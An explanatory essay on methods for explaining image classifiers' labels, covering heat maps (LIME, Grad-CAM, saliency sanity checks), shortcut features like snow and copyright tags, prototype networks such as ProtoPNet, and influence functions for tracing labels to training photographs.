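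They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

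Some of that change might have come from looking twice, since no comparison group looked again without the maps. Twelve students had also worked out the snow's role from the photographs alone. The explanation was still a good one. Ribeiro and colleagues knew it was faithful because they had built the fault themselves, and it explained why the label was "wolf" rather than "husky".

Heat maps don't always explain a contrast so well. LIME explains each label separately, which matters only when there are more than two. Google's Inception network gave one photograph a 32% chance of being an electric guitar and 24% of being an acoustic one. LIME highlighted the fretboard for "electric guitar", and Ribeiro and colleagues took this to explain why the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the fretboard may have raised both scores,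 just as fur and four legs could raise the scores for both "dog" and "wolf".

### The horse and the copyright tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a fault that nobody had planned in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was very accurate on horses. To see why, they passed its output score backwards through the model, dividing it among the pixels so that their shares added up to the whole score. For many horse photographs, the largest shares went to the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the picture's source.

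About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and other photographs generally didn't. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures were collected automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the organisers and entrants of the PASCAL VOC competition had missed the tags for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also checked the heat map's result by editing photographs. They cut the tag out of horse photographs, and the classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply. They then pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the label changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same photographs had heat maps that highlighted the horse and rider, and its score hardly changed when the tag was removed. The difference between the two models had not been visible in their accuracy figures.

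The neural network had a fault too. For some aeroplanes, it relied on the padding that the developers had added to make the pictures square, because the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. People missed this even though they had looked through heat maps for all 20 of the network's labels. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by having a program sort the maps into groups. People can overlook a fault that a heat map shows clearly if the map is one of thousands.

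### Scrambling the weights

LIME has to run the classifier many times. Many other methods get their map from the network's internal calculations, starting with the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

S is the score for a label and x is the list of pixel values. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as that value changes very slightly. The map is bright where the rate is high. The rate does not measure how much the score would change if the pixel were missing. When a network is almost certain of a label, its probability hardly responds to small changes in any pixel, so the gradient of the probability can be close to zero even for pixels that mattered a great deal.

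Raw gradient maps also look speckled, and researchers invented many ways to clean them up. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works back through the network and produces crisp pictures of the object. Grad-CAM uses one of the last layers to produce a coarse map of regions.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test of whether these maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map each time. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained the network's labels should have changed completely.

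Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and still showed the outline of a bird when the network no longer had any information about birds. Adebayo and colleagues compared them to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. With some other methods, the outline of the bird survived, but which parts counted for the label and which against it became random almost at once. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for real explanations.

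This resembles the photograph swap, where people's false explanations were as detailed and confident as their true ones. But guided backpropagation may work better than the test suggested. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. When a photograph contains only a bird, nearly any map will have a bird in it, so getting the same map from a random network is weaker evidence that the method is useless than it seems.

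### Heat maps in 2026

Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and calculate how much each square should influence the others. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 heat-map methods on eight networks, seven of them transformers of various kinds, using 1,000 photographs. For each network, they ranked the methods by how often a map's brightest point fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between the networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean that the rankings were identical. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the box 98% of the time on the older network that wasn't a transformer, but only 55% of the time on one of the transformers, where a random point would have done so 61% of the time.

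The box is an easy target. For six of the methods, Nishankar and colleagues also measured what share of the map's brightness fell within the object's exact outline. No method averaged more than 60% on any network, though a random map would have scored only 18%.

These scores measure whether a map looks sensible, but a map can be faithful to the network without looking sensible. A faithful map of the wolf classifier would highlight the snow and score close to zero. So a low score could mean that the map is bad or that the network uses the background.

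Measuring faithfulness directly is harder. One standard score is calculated by altering small sets of pixels and measuring whether the output falls most when those pixels are bright on the map. Nishankar and colleagues found that this score averaged close to zero for every method and did not distinguish any method from another. They used the standard setting, which alters 224 of about 50,000 pixels at a time, so there may have been little effect to detect.

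Covering larger areas gives a clearer result. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) describes a test that blanks out all 196 squares of an image one by one, first from most to least important according to the map, then in reverse. If the map is faithful, performance should drop much sooner in the first case. The score is the difference between the areas under the two performance curves, and a map with no information would score about 0. Attention rollout, an early method for transformers, scored 0.27, and the paper's new method scored 0.38. Current maps therefore contain information about what affects the label, though blanked squares raise the same problem as the smudge left by painting out a collar.

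Researchers still have no agreed way to decide which map is best. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, list half a dozen measures and conclude that none is an accepted standard. They also report that on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM and similar methods often failed checks on whether their maps were reproducible and whether the maps changed when the network's weights did.

### A baseball made of noise

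Heat maps work best when the evidence for a label is in a few places, but it may be spread over the whole image. Suppose a network gives a picture of random noise a 0.01% chance of being a baseball. If someone makes each pixel very slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the baseball score, the network may then give a chance close to 100%, even though a person will see the same noise as before.

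A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose each number changes by 0.004, about one step of brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for "baseball" rises at an average rate of 0.02 per unit of change in each number. The score then rises by 150,000 × 0.004 × 0.02 = 12. If the other scores stay the same, the odds of "baseball" increase by a factor of e^12, or about 163,000, which raises its probability from 0.01% to 94%.

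One could say that this already explains the label, because every pixel contributes slightly to "baseball" and the contributions add up. An opponent would reply that this only restates the procedure, and that a real explanation has to be shorter than the procedure and should stay much the same from one picture to the next. "A white sphere with curved stitching" fits baseballs in many kinds of light and from many angles, whereas the list of contributions would be different for every image of noise.

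The first claim is right about faithfulness, because the tendencies did produce the label, as anyone can check by reversing the changes. They also explain why the label is "baseball" now when it wasn't before. But a list of 150,000 tendencies is as useless to a reader as a printout of the weights. The useful part is that somebody adjusted every pixel to raise the baseball score, and that doesn't explain why the network responds to such adjustments.

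Calling the tendencies the network's reasons would also be a mistake. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that the outputs of these methods are better understood as causal explanations, because giving someone's reasons assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. The tiny changes caused the label, but no one would give them as a reason to think the picture shows a baseball.

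The opponent's demand for brevity would make an explanation easier to use, but the true cause may not be brief. Anyone who insisted on a short description of the noise in terms of shapes would probably get a false one. Such a description could be true if the adjustments had built up a faint baseball that people can't see under the noise. A noise-reduction program might bring it out, and if curved stitching appeared, the short explanation would be right. It seems more likely that the adjustments exploit a weakness in the network.

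The demand for stability is more reasonable. "Snow" was a good explanation of the wolf classifier because it held for 60 new photographs. The tag explanation held too, since the tag still produced "horse" when it was added to a picture of a Ferrari. But an explanation can also be stable because it has nothing to do with how the classification was made. The guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when the weights were random. A person's "white sphere with curved stitching" might be stable for the same reason, because it describes baseballs and she would say it however she had recognised this one. Explanations should hold across pictures of the same thing and change when the classifier changes, but we can't test the second condition on a person because we can't scramble her visual system.

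### What it is about the eye

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates explanations that locate the important regions of an image from explanations that give their meaning. Even a perfectly faithful heat map only locates them, whereas people's explanations also give the meaning. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a viewer can't tell from a bright patch on a bird's head whether the network has learned to detect beaks or just bright areas.

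Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, interviewed experts as they identified birds from photographs and made diagnoses from X-rays. One birder circled the legs, bill, eye, wings and tail of a small grey bird, as a heat map might have, but also commented on each. The birder said it was a vireo because its legs and bill were thicker than a warbler's, and a Bell's vireo because it had faint eye markings and weak wing bars. It was most likely to be mistaken for a gray vireo, which lacks the Bell's vireo's greenish tinge. A radiologist circled some spots on a lung and added that they were dense, numerous and of different sizes, which suggested a cancer that had spread.

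Both experts were explaining a contrast, which a coloured patch can't do by itself. The students in the wolf experiment could supply the missing word because anyone who sees a highlighted patch of snow will think "snow", but few people who see a vireo's eye highlighted will think "broken eye-ring".

Pazzani and colleagues also asked 21 expert birdwatchers whether they would recommend different kinds of explanation for identifying a bird, on a scale from 1 to 7. Labelled arrows, like those in a field guide, had a median rating of 6.5, and Grad-CAM heat maps had a median of 2. In a second study, 336 students learned to tell apart pairs of similar species. Those who saw heat maps learned no faster than those who only heard the right answer, even though the researchers had drawn the maps by hand to highlight the right features. Students who saw labelled arrows learned faster than either of the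 other groups.

This is good evidence that labelled arrows are better for teaching people about birds. Another example from Pazzani and colleagues shows that explaining a network's label is a different job. They trained two networks on the same photographs, with different random starting weights, and looked at the heat maps for one bird. Birdwatchers use two marks to distinguish this species from similar ones, and each network had picked up only one of them. Pazzani and colleagues think that users should hear about both marks, and someone learning about birds should. But an explanation that mentioned both would be a justification of the label and a false account of how either network had produced it.

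### Guessing what the bright patch means

Somebody therefore has to guess what about a highlighted region affects the label, and the guess could easily be wrong. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that such guesses need to make predictions that could fail. Otherwise they risk being "just so stories", like those that some evolutionary biologists can invent for any feature of any animal. Boge and Mosig are mainly interested in what scientists can learn about the world from a model, but the rule works equally well for explanations of the model itself.

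To say when a result favours one explanation over its rivals, they borrow a measure of explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. For an explanation H and a result E, it is

(P(H given E) − P(H given not E)) / (P(H given E) + P(H given not E))

and it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the horse classifier relies on the tag or on the grass behind it. The bright corner on the heat map is just as probable either way, so it scores 0. Now she pastes the tag onto the Ferrari. If she expected the label to change with 95% probability on the tag theory and 5% on the grass theory, the change makes her 95% sure of the tag, and no change would have left her 5% sure. The result scores (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9.

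Boge and Mosig give a medical example. Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained a tumour. Its maps highlighted certain regions, but looking at the images again couldn't show whether these were the tumours or only bright pixels. The researchers therefore stained the tissue itself, a standard way to find tumours, and the stained areas agreed with the maps.

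In another cancer study, the highlighted regions fitted what doctors already believed about how a type of tumour develops. Boge and Mosig don't count this as a test of that belief, because the researchers had used it to interpret the map. The photograph of the dog invites the same circular reasoning. If the map highlights the ears, someone who knows that many dogs have drooping ears may conclude that the network responded to the droop, when it might have responded to their dark colour or to the outline of the head. To test this, a researcher could edit the photograph so that the ears stand up but keep their colour, and make a second version in which they droop but are paler. If only the first edit lowers the dog score, she has good evidence that the droop matters.

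## A bird identified by comparison with remembered examples

A heat map leaves the viewer to guess what about the ears affected the label. Another way to explain the label "dog" is to put photographs of known dogs beside the new one so the viewer can see the resemblance. People often explain by example in this way, because many things are easier to recognise than to describe. Such an explanation is faithful only if the label came from a comparison with examples. That may be true of people, and some neural networks are designed to work that way.

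### Average dogs and remembered dogs

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that everyday categories don't have strict definitions, and that some members are better examples than others. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird. As Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) summarise Rosch's theory in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, people classify an object by comparing it with a mental prototype that captures the central tendency of the category. Someone who sees the grey animal would compare it with something like an average dog, which may not match any dog she has ever met.

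The psychologists Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people instead remember individual examples, called exemplars, and compare the new thing with all of them. They taught people to sort simple figures into two groups. One figure was close to its group's average but closely resembled members of the other group. People found it harder to learn than a less average figure that closely resembled two members of its own group. Comparison with remembered examples can explain this result, but comparison with an average can't. Critics replied that people had only nine figures to learn, few enough to memorise, and that they may rely on averages when a category is large.

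On either theory, a resemblance could be what caused a person's label, although that doesn't mean she can report which memories she used.

### The same four memories, two different answers

Robert Nosofsky turned the exemplar theory into a calculation in the 1980s. In its simplest form, each remembered example has a weight of e^(−d), where d is its distance from the new case. An identical example has a weight of 1, an example at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.14. The probability of "dog" is the total weight of the dogs divided by the total weight of all the examples.

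Suppose somebody sees a dog standing in snow and remembers two dogs on grass and two wolves in snow. The middle columns of this invented example use a distance measure that depends mostly on the animal, and the last two use one that gives more weight to the background.

| Remembered example | Distance | Counts as | Distance with more weight on background | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | 0.5 | 0.607 | 1.5 | 0.223 |
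| Second dog | 1.0 | 0.368 | 2.0 | 0.135 |
| First wolf | 0.8 | 0.449 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| Second wolf | 2.0 | 0.135 | 1.0 | 0.368 |

The probability of "dog" depends on the measure, even with the same photograph and the same memories. With the first measure, the dogs count as 0.974 out of a total of 1.559, so the probability is 62.5%. With the second, they count as 0.358 out of 1.333, so the probability is 27%.

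The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). Any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so calling them similar is almost uninformative until we specify the respect. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander might group the suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destination. But once we name the respect, the word "similar" adds nothing, since saying that two animals are similar in having drooping ears means only that both have drooping ears.

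Nosofsky's theory addresses the first half of this by giving each feature a weight that specifies how much it counts. But then much of the explanation is in the weights. Someone who sees only the four remembered animals can't tell which measure produced the label, or even which label it produced.

When one person tells another that two things are similar, leaving out how they are similar is often harmless. Psychologists have found regularities in how people judge similarity, and *Aligned Machine* (2026) cites research in which people prioritized the relations between a thing's parts over its surface features. A listener who is told that an animal looks like a spaniel can therefore make a decent guess at which similarities the speaker means, since she would probably compare animals in much the same way. She has less reason to assume that a neural network compares them as she does.

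### A network that compares patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet that has to classify by comparison. They trained it on a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It labels a new photograph in four steps:

1. The layers of an ordinary image network divide the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describe each patch by a list of at least 128 numbers.
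2. The network compares these patches with its prototypes, of which it has ten for each species, or 2,000 altogether. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch from a training photograph, such as the head of a particular sparrow.
3. For each prototype, it calculates a similarity score for every patch in the grid and keeps only the highest.
4. It multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights, adds them up for each species, and converts the totals into probabilities.

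The similarity score is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two lists of numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. As with Nosofsky's rule, close matches count for far more than distant ones.

Training adjusts the network so that each photograph has a patch close to some prototype of its own species and its patches are far from the prototypes of other species. At first the prototypes are lists of numbers that can't be viewed as pictures. Chen and colleagues then replace each one with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that there is a real picture to show.

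For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet matches the bird's head with a prototype head, at a score of 6.499, and its wing with a prototype wing, at 4.392. Its explanation shows these scores and their weights, so anyone can add up the points for the woodpecker and compare them with the points for another species. This comparison provides a kind of contrastive explanation that heat maps don't offer.

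This method loses little accuracy. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six ordinary networks and compared each version with the original on cropped photographs. ProtoPNet was more accurate than two of the originals and less accurate than the other four. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, from 81.5% to 78.0%. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%.

Chen and colleagues stress that the comparisons are part of the calculation, unlike explanations fitted to a finished network. This is an advantage, and it makes steps 3 and 4 about as transparent as a scoring sheet. But step 1 is still an ordinary opaque network, and it determines which patches are close together, so Goodman's question still applies. In *This looks like what?*, a review of 53 papers on such networks, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) point out that one can't tell from a similarity score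 whether the match was in colour, shape or texture.

### A head on a stomach

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether ProtoPNet's measure of similarity agrees with people's judgement. They took photographs that the network labelled correctly and altered chosen patches too slightly for a person to see, aiming to move a prototype's best match to an obviously wrong place. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the photograph. After the change, it matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score, and the network still labelled the photograph correctly.

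Hoffmann and colleagues measured how easy this was by taking 200 photographs for each network and trying to move any of the five best-matching prototypes to any other part of the picture. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one version of ProtoPNet and 93% with another.

The absurd explanation was faithful in a narrow sense, because the network had given the stomach a high score for that prototype and the score did count towards the label. But the explanation went wrong because "this looks like that" has a different meaning in the network's calculation than it does to a person reading it.

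Few photographs contain noise designed to mislead, so Hoffmann and colleagues also tested a more ordinary change, JPEG compression. They heavily compressed all the photographs of a randomly chosen half of the species, though people could hardly tell the results from the originals. Such a difference could easily arise if the photographs came from two sources. A ProtoPNet trained on this collection was right about 80% of the time on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% of the time on the uncompressed originals. That is roughly the accuracy it would have if it still recognised the species whose photographs had not been compressed and failed on nearly all the others.

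The compression had become evidence for the label, much like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. A heat map could at least highlight the tag, but ProtoPNet's explanation showed two patches of bird side by side, with no indication that the compression mattered.

Changes to training reduce both faults. Compressing a random half of the photographs during training brought accuracy on the originals back to 76%, about the network's normal level, and made the similarity scores much steadier. Training the network to resist designed noise cut the success rate of the stomach trick from 99.5% to 34%, but also lowered accuracy on birds from 76% to 56%.

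### Do the comparisons help anyone?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran user studies called *HIVE*, in which 950 people recruited online judged explanations from four methods, with 50 people in each study. For ProtoPNet, participants saw a photograph of a bird and the matches between its parts and the prototypes. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so people had to rely on the explanation, and left out most of the technical detail because people in pilot studies had found it too much.

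Participants believed 73.2% of the correct labels and 53.6% of the wrong ones. If a network is right 80% of the time, as ProtoPNet roughly is, these figures imply that its label is right about 85% of the time when the explanation convinces a viewer and about 70% of the time when it doesn't. The explanation therefore helps viewers judge whether to trust the label, but not much.

In another task, participants saw four possible labels for a bird, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM heat maps, compared with 25% for guessing. When they saw one label at a time, however, they believed even more of the wrong labels with Grad-CAM (67.2%) than with ProtoPNet.

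Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant agreement, but the results leaned towards agreement, so they are weaker evidence of a gap than Hoffmann's experiments.

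On average, participants in these studies would have preferred an unexplained model only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one. ProtoPNet's loss of accuracy is well below both figures. The participants were willing to give up quite a lot of accuracy for explanations that did little to help them spot mistakes.

Karolczak and Stefanowski are more hopeful. They argue that people can compare the prototype a model shows them with their own mental prototype, and that a mismatch will make them stop and think. Most participants in HIVE had no mental prototype of a Brewer's sparrow, so the study doesn't refute this, but it does suggest that the benefit depends on already knowing the subject. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend prototypes for people without a background in machine learning, which is reasonable for doctors looking at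 cases in their own field, but less so for customers.

### Two penguins with one explanation

A viewer who sees exactly the resemblance that the network measured may still lack the information to explain the label. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. Here are its weights and the similarity scores for two photographs.

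| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Score, photograph 1 | Score, photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Photograph 1 gets 47 points for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the label is "royal penguin". If the network shows only its best match, the explanation is that the bird's beak matches a royal penguin's, with a score of 8. Photograph 2 has the same best match with the same score, but it gets 137 points for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so its label is "emperor penguin". The beak match therefore can't fully explain why photograph 1 was labeled "royal penguin".

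Soria and colleagues therefore look for a sufficient set of comparisons, one that guarantees the label. One of their methods starts with the best match and adds the next best until no possible scores for the remaining prototypes could change the outcome. For photograph 1, two comparisons are enough. The royal beak scored 8, the emperor's neck patch scored 3, and everything else scored 3 or less. Even in the worst case for "royal", where the emperor's beak and the black back each score 3 and the royal crest scores 0, "royal" wins by 95 points to 81.

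A resemblance to the wrong species makes the set of comparisons sufficient, because it limits the evidence for "emperor", which the royal beak alone could not do. The set then explains why the bird is a royal penguin rather than an emperor, and photograph 2 no longer fits the explanation.

Real networks need far more than two comparisons. For the 200 bird species, a sufficient set contained 239 prototypes on average, while ProtoPNet's explanations usually show ten. The average was 217 when the label was right and 352 when it was wrong. Correctly labelled cars needed about 12, and handwritten digits were the only images with an overall average below ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations from these networks were misleading, in the sense that they didn't guarantee the label.

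Another, cleverer method uses pairs of patches and prototypes. If a patch is very close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from a second, then the patch must also be far from the second, and the explanation can leave that comparison out. On one collection of tiny pictures, this cut the average for correct labels from 37 comparisons to 7. For birds, an explanation needed 671 pairs when the label was right and all 98,000 when it was wrong.

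A sufficient set is a deduction of the sort Hempel and Oppenheim wanted, with the unnecessary premises removed. Soria and colleagues admit that people could hardly interpret a set as large as 239 comparisons. They regard the size as a finding about the networks, whose labels depend on many small resemblances.

However, it seems too strong to call every explanation that falls short of a guarantee "misleading". The method has to allow for any combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph of a bird would produce, so ten comparisons might settle the label for every real photograph and still fail the test. Nearly all the explanations that people give would fail it too. The penguin example shows that an omission can matter, but not how often. The sets may have a more practical use, because an unusually long one is a warning that the label could be wrong.

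### Shorter explanations and better prototypes

One way to shorten an explanation is to shorten the calculation. Peng, He and Chen (2025) did this in *ProtoSolo*, a network in which only the best-matching prototype for each species counts towards that species' score. Explaining why a bird was classified as an American redstart rather than a Swainson's warbler then takes only one comparison for each species. Peng and colleagues report that the network is about as accurate as the best earlier prototype networks. However, they skip the step that replaces each prototype with a real image patch, so the viewer sees the training example closest to the prototype rather than the prototype itself.

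Having many prototypes doesn't guarantee varied evidence, either. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), several prototypes for the same label tend to match the same region of the image, so ten comparisons may amount to one repeated. Elhadri and colleagues add that retraining the same kind of network can produce different prototypes. Guarantees like the one in the penguin example used to be available only for networks that measure straight-line distance. In *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), Soria, Grastien and colleagues extended them to newer designs, many of which compare the angles between lists of numbers instead.

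Other researchers have addressed Goodman's question directly. For data in tables, *Alike Parts* (2026) describes a method that finds the nearest prototype to a case and marks the features important to both. Features in a table already have names, such as income or age, but those in a photograph don't. For photographs, Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property of a patch, such as its colour, to see whether the patch still matches the prototype. They warn against simply asking a language model to describe the resemblance, because its description may be unrelated to how the network made the match.

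Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) separate what a part is from how it looks. Their system, *DisParQ*, describes a photograph using at most 16 parts from a stock of 1,024 and adds a code for the appearance of each, so two wheels can match as wheels and still differ in type. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 labels, it labelled 83.2% of images correctly, against 83.4% for the network it was built on. Comparison with stored parts therefore no longer has to reduce accuracy much. But DisParQ passes its parts through another small neural network before it reaches a label, so a viewer can't add up the points as they can with ProtoPNet.

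In *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification*, Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues (2026) kept the simple addition. Their prototypes are sets of 4 to 12 small patches that can lie anywhere on the animal, and a patch with no good match can drop out. A gazelle in profile shows only one horn, and older methods would have matched the missing one to some piece of the background. On 240 photographs from cameras not used in training, the network did about as well as a simple classifier that used the same image features without prototypes.

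The most influential prototypes matched the horns, neck and body, the same parts that wildlife managers use. An ecologist can therefore see whether the evidence came from the animal or from the bushes behind it. A match on the horns is encouraging because males have long, thick, ringed horns and females have short, thin, smooth ones, but it doesn't show whether the model used the length or the rings.

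## A label traced back to the training photographs

Unlike a prototype network, an ordinary classifier keeps only its weights after training, not any examples. Its labels still depend on the training photographs, because different photographs would have produced different weights.

To say that an animal was labeled "dog" because of earlier examples can therefore mean that the animal resembles them, or that the label would have been different without them. Similarity rules and prototype networks deal with resemblance. A small invented case shows how much resemblance and dependence can differ.

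### The dog at 13

Suppose a classifier gives each photograph a single number. The dog photographs in its training set are numbered 5, 6 and 13, so their average is 8. The wolf photographs are numbered 11, 12 and 13, and average 12. The classifier gives a new photograph the label whose average is nearer. A photograph numbered 9 is 1 away from the dog average and 3 away from the wolf average, so the classifier labels it "dog".

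The training photograph most like it is the wolf at 11. We can find out which photographs the label depends on by removing each one in turn and recalculating the averages.

| Photograph removed | Its distance from the new one | Dog average | Wolf average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8 | 12 | dog |
| Dog at 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 12 | dog |
| Dog at 6 | 3 | 9 | 12 | dog |
| Dog at 13 | 4 | 5.5 | 12 | wolf |
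| Wolf at 11 | 2 | 8 | 12.5 | dog |
| Wolf at 12 | 3 | 8 | 12 | dog |
| Wolf at 13 | 4 | 8 | 11.5 | dog |

The dog at 13 is the only photograph whose removal changes the label. It is no more like the new photograph than the wolf at 13 is, and the classifier would label this dog "wolf". But removing a photograph and retraining the classifier is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so the dog at 13 is a cause of the label and the wolf at 11 isn't.

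Some of the other photographs have surprising effects. The dog at 6 most resembles the new photograph, yet it counted against "dog", because without it the dog average would be exactly 9. The wolf at 13 counted in favour of "dog", because without it the wolf average would be closer to 9.

If somebody mislabelled the photograph at 13 and it really shows a wolf, the explanation is still accurate, but the new label depends on a mistake. Dependence can also be hard to find. If we add a second dog at 13, removing any single photograph leaves the label at "dog", but removing both dogs at 13 changes it to "wolf".

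### Estimating the effect without retraining

Testing a million photographs this way would take a million rounds of training. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used a technique from statistics to estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing an example.

Influence functions estimate the change in the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a photograph. It is close to zero when the model gives the right label a probability near 100%, and it rises as that probability falls. Removing a training photograph z changes the loss on a new photograph t by about

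(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- n is the number of training photographs.
- ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes as each weight increases. It tends to be large for photographs that the model gets wrong, so odd or mislabelled ones often have a lot of influence.
- H describes how the average loss over all the training photographs curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is large in directions where the weights can move without doing much harm to the other photographs.
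- ∇L(t) lists how fast the loss on the new photograph changes as each weight increases, and so converts the movement of the weights into a change in that loss.

A positive result means that the model would do worse on the new photograph without z, so z helped.

The formula extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change, so it is inaccurate when one dog out of three is removed. If the loss is the squared distance from the average, the formula estimates that removing the dog at 13 would lower the dog average from 8 to 6.33, but the actual average would be 5.5. Since 6.33 is still closer to 9 than the wolf average is, the formula wrongly predicts that the label would stay the same. With thousands of dogs, this error would be negligible.

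Koh and Liang used influence functions to compare two models that distinguished dogs from fish, both trained on 900 photographs of each animal. One was Google's Inception network with only its last layer retrained. The other was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which here compared images pixel by pixel. Both models correctly labelled the same photograph "fish".

The older model's label depended mostly on training images with similar pixels. Among these, fish mostly helped and dogs mostly hurt, while images with very different pixels had almost no influence. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel similarity, and images of either animal could help or hurt. Some of the most helpful photographs were of dogs that were very different from the fish, even by the network's own measure of similarity.

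The two models therefore reached the same correct label in different ways. Koh and Liang looked at the most helpful photographs and concluded that Inception had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish, while the other model had matched images superficially. They may be right, but the scores only show which photographs mattered. We still have to guess what mattered about them, as we do with a bright patch on a heat map. The scores also cover only the 1,800 photographs used to train the last layer. Inception's other layers were already trained, and the explanation leaves out the photographs used to train them.

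The method is most useful when a label depends on a few examples. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 young children from a set of data on diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Three of the remaining four children had returned, and the model misclassified many other children. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang traced one of the mistakes, those four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients.

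### Names that look Japanese

Influential training examples can be strange explanations for a label. *RelatIF* (2020) describes a model that predicts which language a surname comes from. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the most influential training examples included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, all Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese. The dog at 13 is a similar case, because the classifier would have labeled it a wolf.

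According to *AIDE* (2024), such examples can influence many labels at once just because they are unusual. *RelatIF* corrects for this by scoring each example relative to its overall influence on the model. The top examples for Vasyukov then include Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Haryukov, which look much more like an explanation. The correction makes sense for finding out what is special about this label. But people would probably prefer the similar names anyway, and that preference isn't evidence that the label depended on those examples.

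Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, tested whether a network's labels depend on the training images most similar to the ones being labelled. They took 500 test images, removed their nearest neighbours (the training images that the network represented most similarly), and retrained the network from scratch. Removing up to 20 neighbours changed at most 1% of labels for handwritten digits, but about a fifth for CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. However, removing 20 neighbours changed no more labels than removing one, so many of the changes probably came from the retraining itself.

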